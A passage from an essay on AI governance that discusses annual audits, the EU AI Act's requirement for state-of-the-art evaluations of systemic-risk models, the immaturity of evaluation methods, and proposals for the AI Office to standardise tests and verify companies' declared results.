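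Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. These work well for checking procedures that change slowly, such as who can approve a release or how staff report incidents, but poorly for checking models, which a developer may replace several times between audits. Auditors could still check whether the company had run the right tests on each model and reported the results accurately.

### Laws that outrun the methods

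Some legal duties assume technical methods that researchers haven't yet developed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* argues that many obstacles to governing AI are at least partly technical, so passing a law doesn't remove them.

The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. But GovAI's review of biological risk showed that developers still have no common way to measure that risk, even though they have studied it for years. In October 2026 the AI Office was still deciding how to judge whether an evaluator is qualified. A developer can therefore choose a method that makes its model look safer, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the choice was unlawful.

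The drafters chose "state of the art" so that the duty could become stricter as methods improve, without a new law. A legal requirement also gives companies a reason to pay for better methods. If legislators had waited for a settled science of evaluation, the Commission would have had no power to question anyone in 2026. But the available methods limit what the duty can achieve, so a company can comply fully and still know little about how its model will behave in use.

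The AI Office could standardise parts of an evaluation now by requiring every developer to measure uplift against both the internet alone and last year's models, and to disclose the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results, because the EU's most demanding rules depend on what companies declare. Rerunning a sample of the published tests would be a practical start. The Commission can already demand the access to models that this requires, but it would need more staff.
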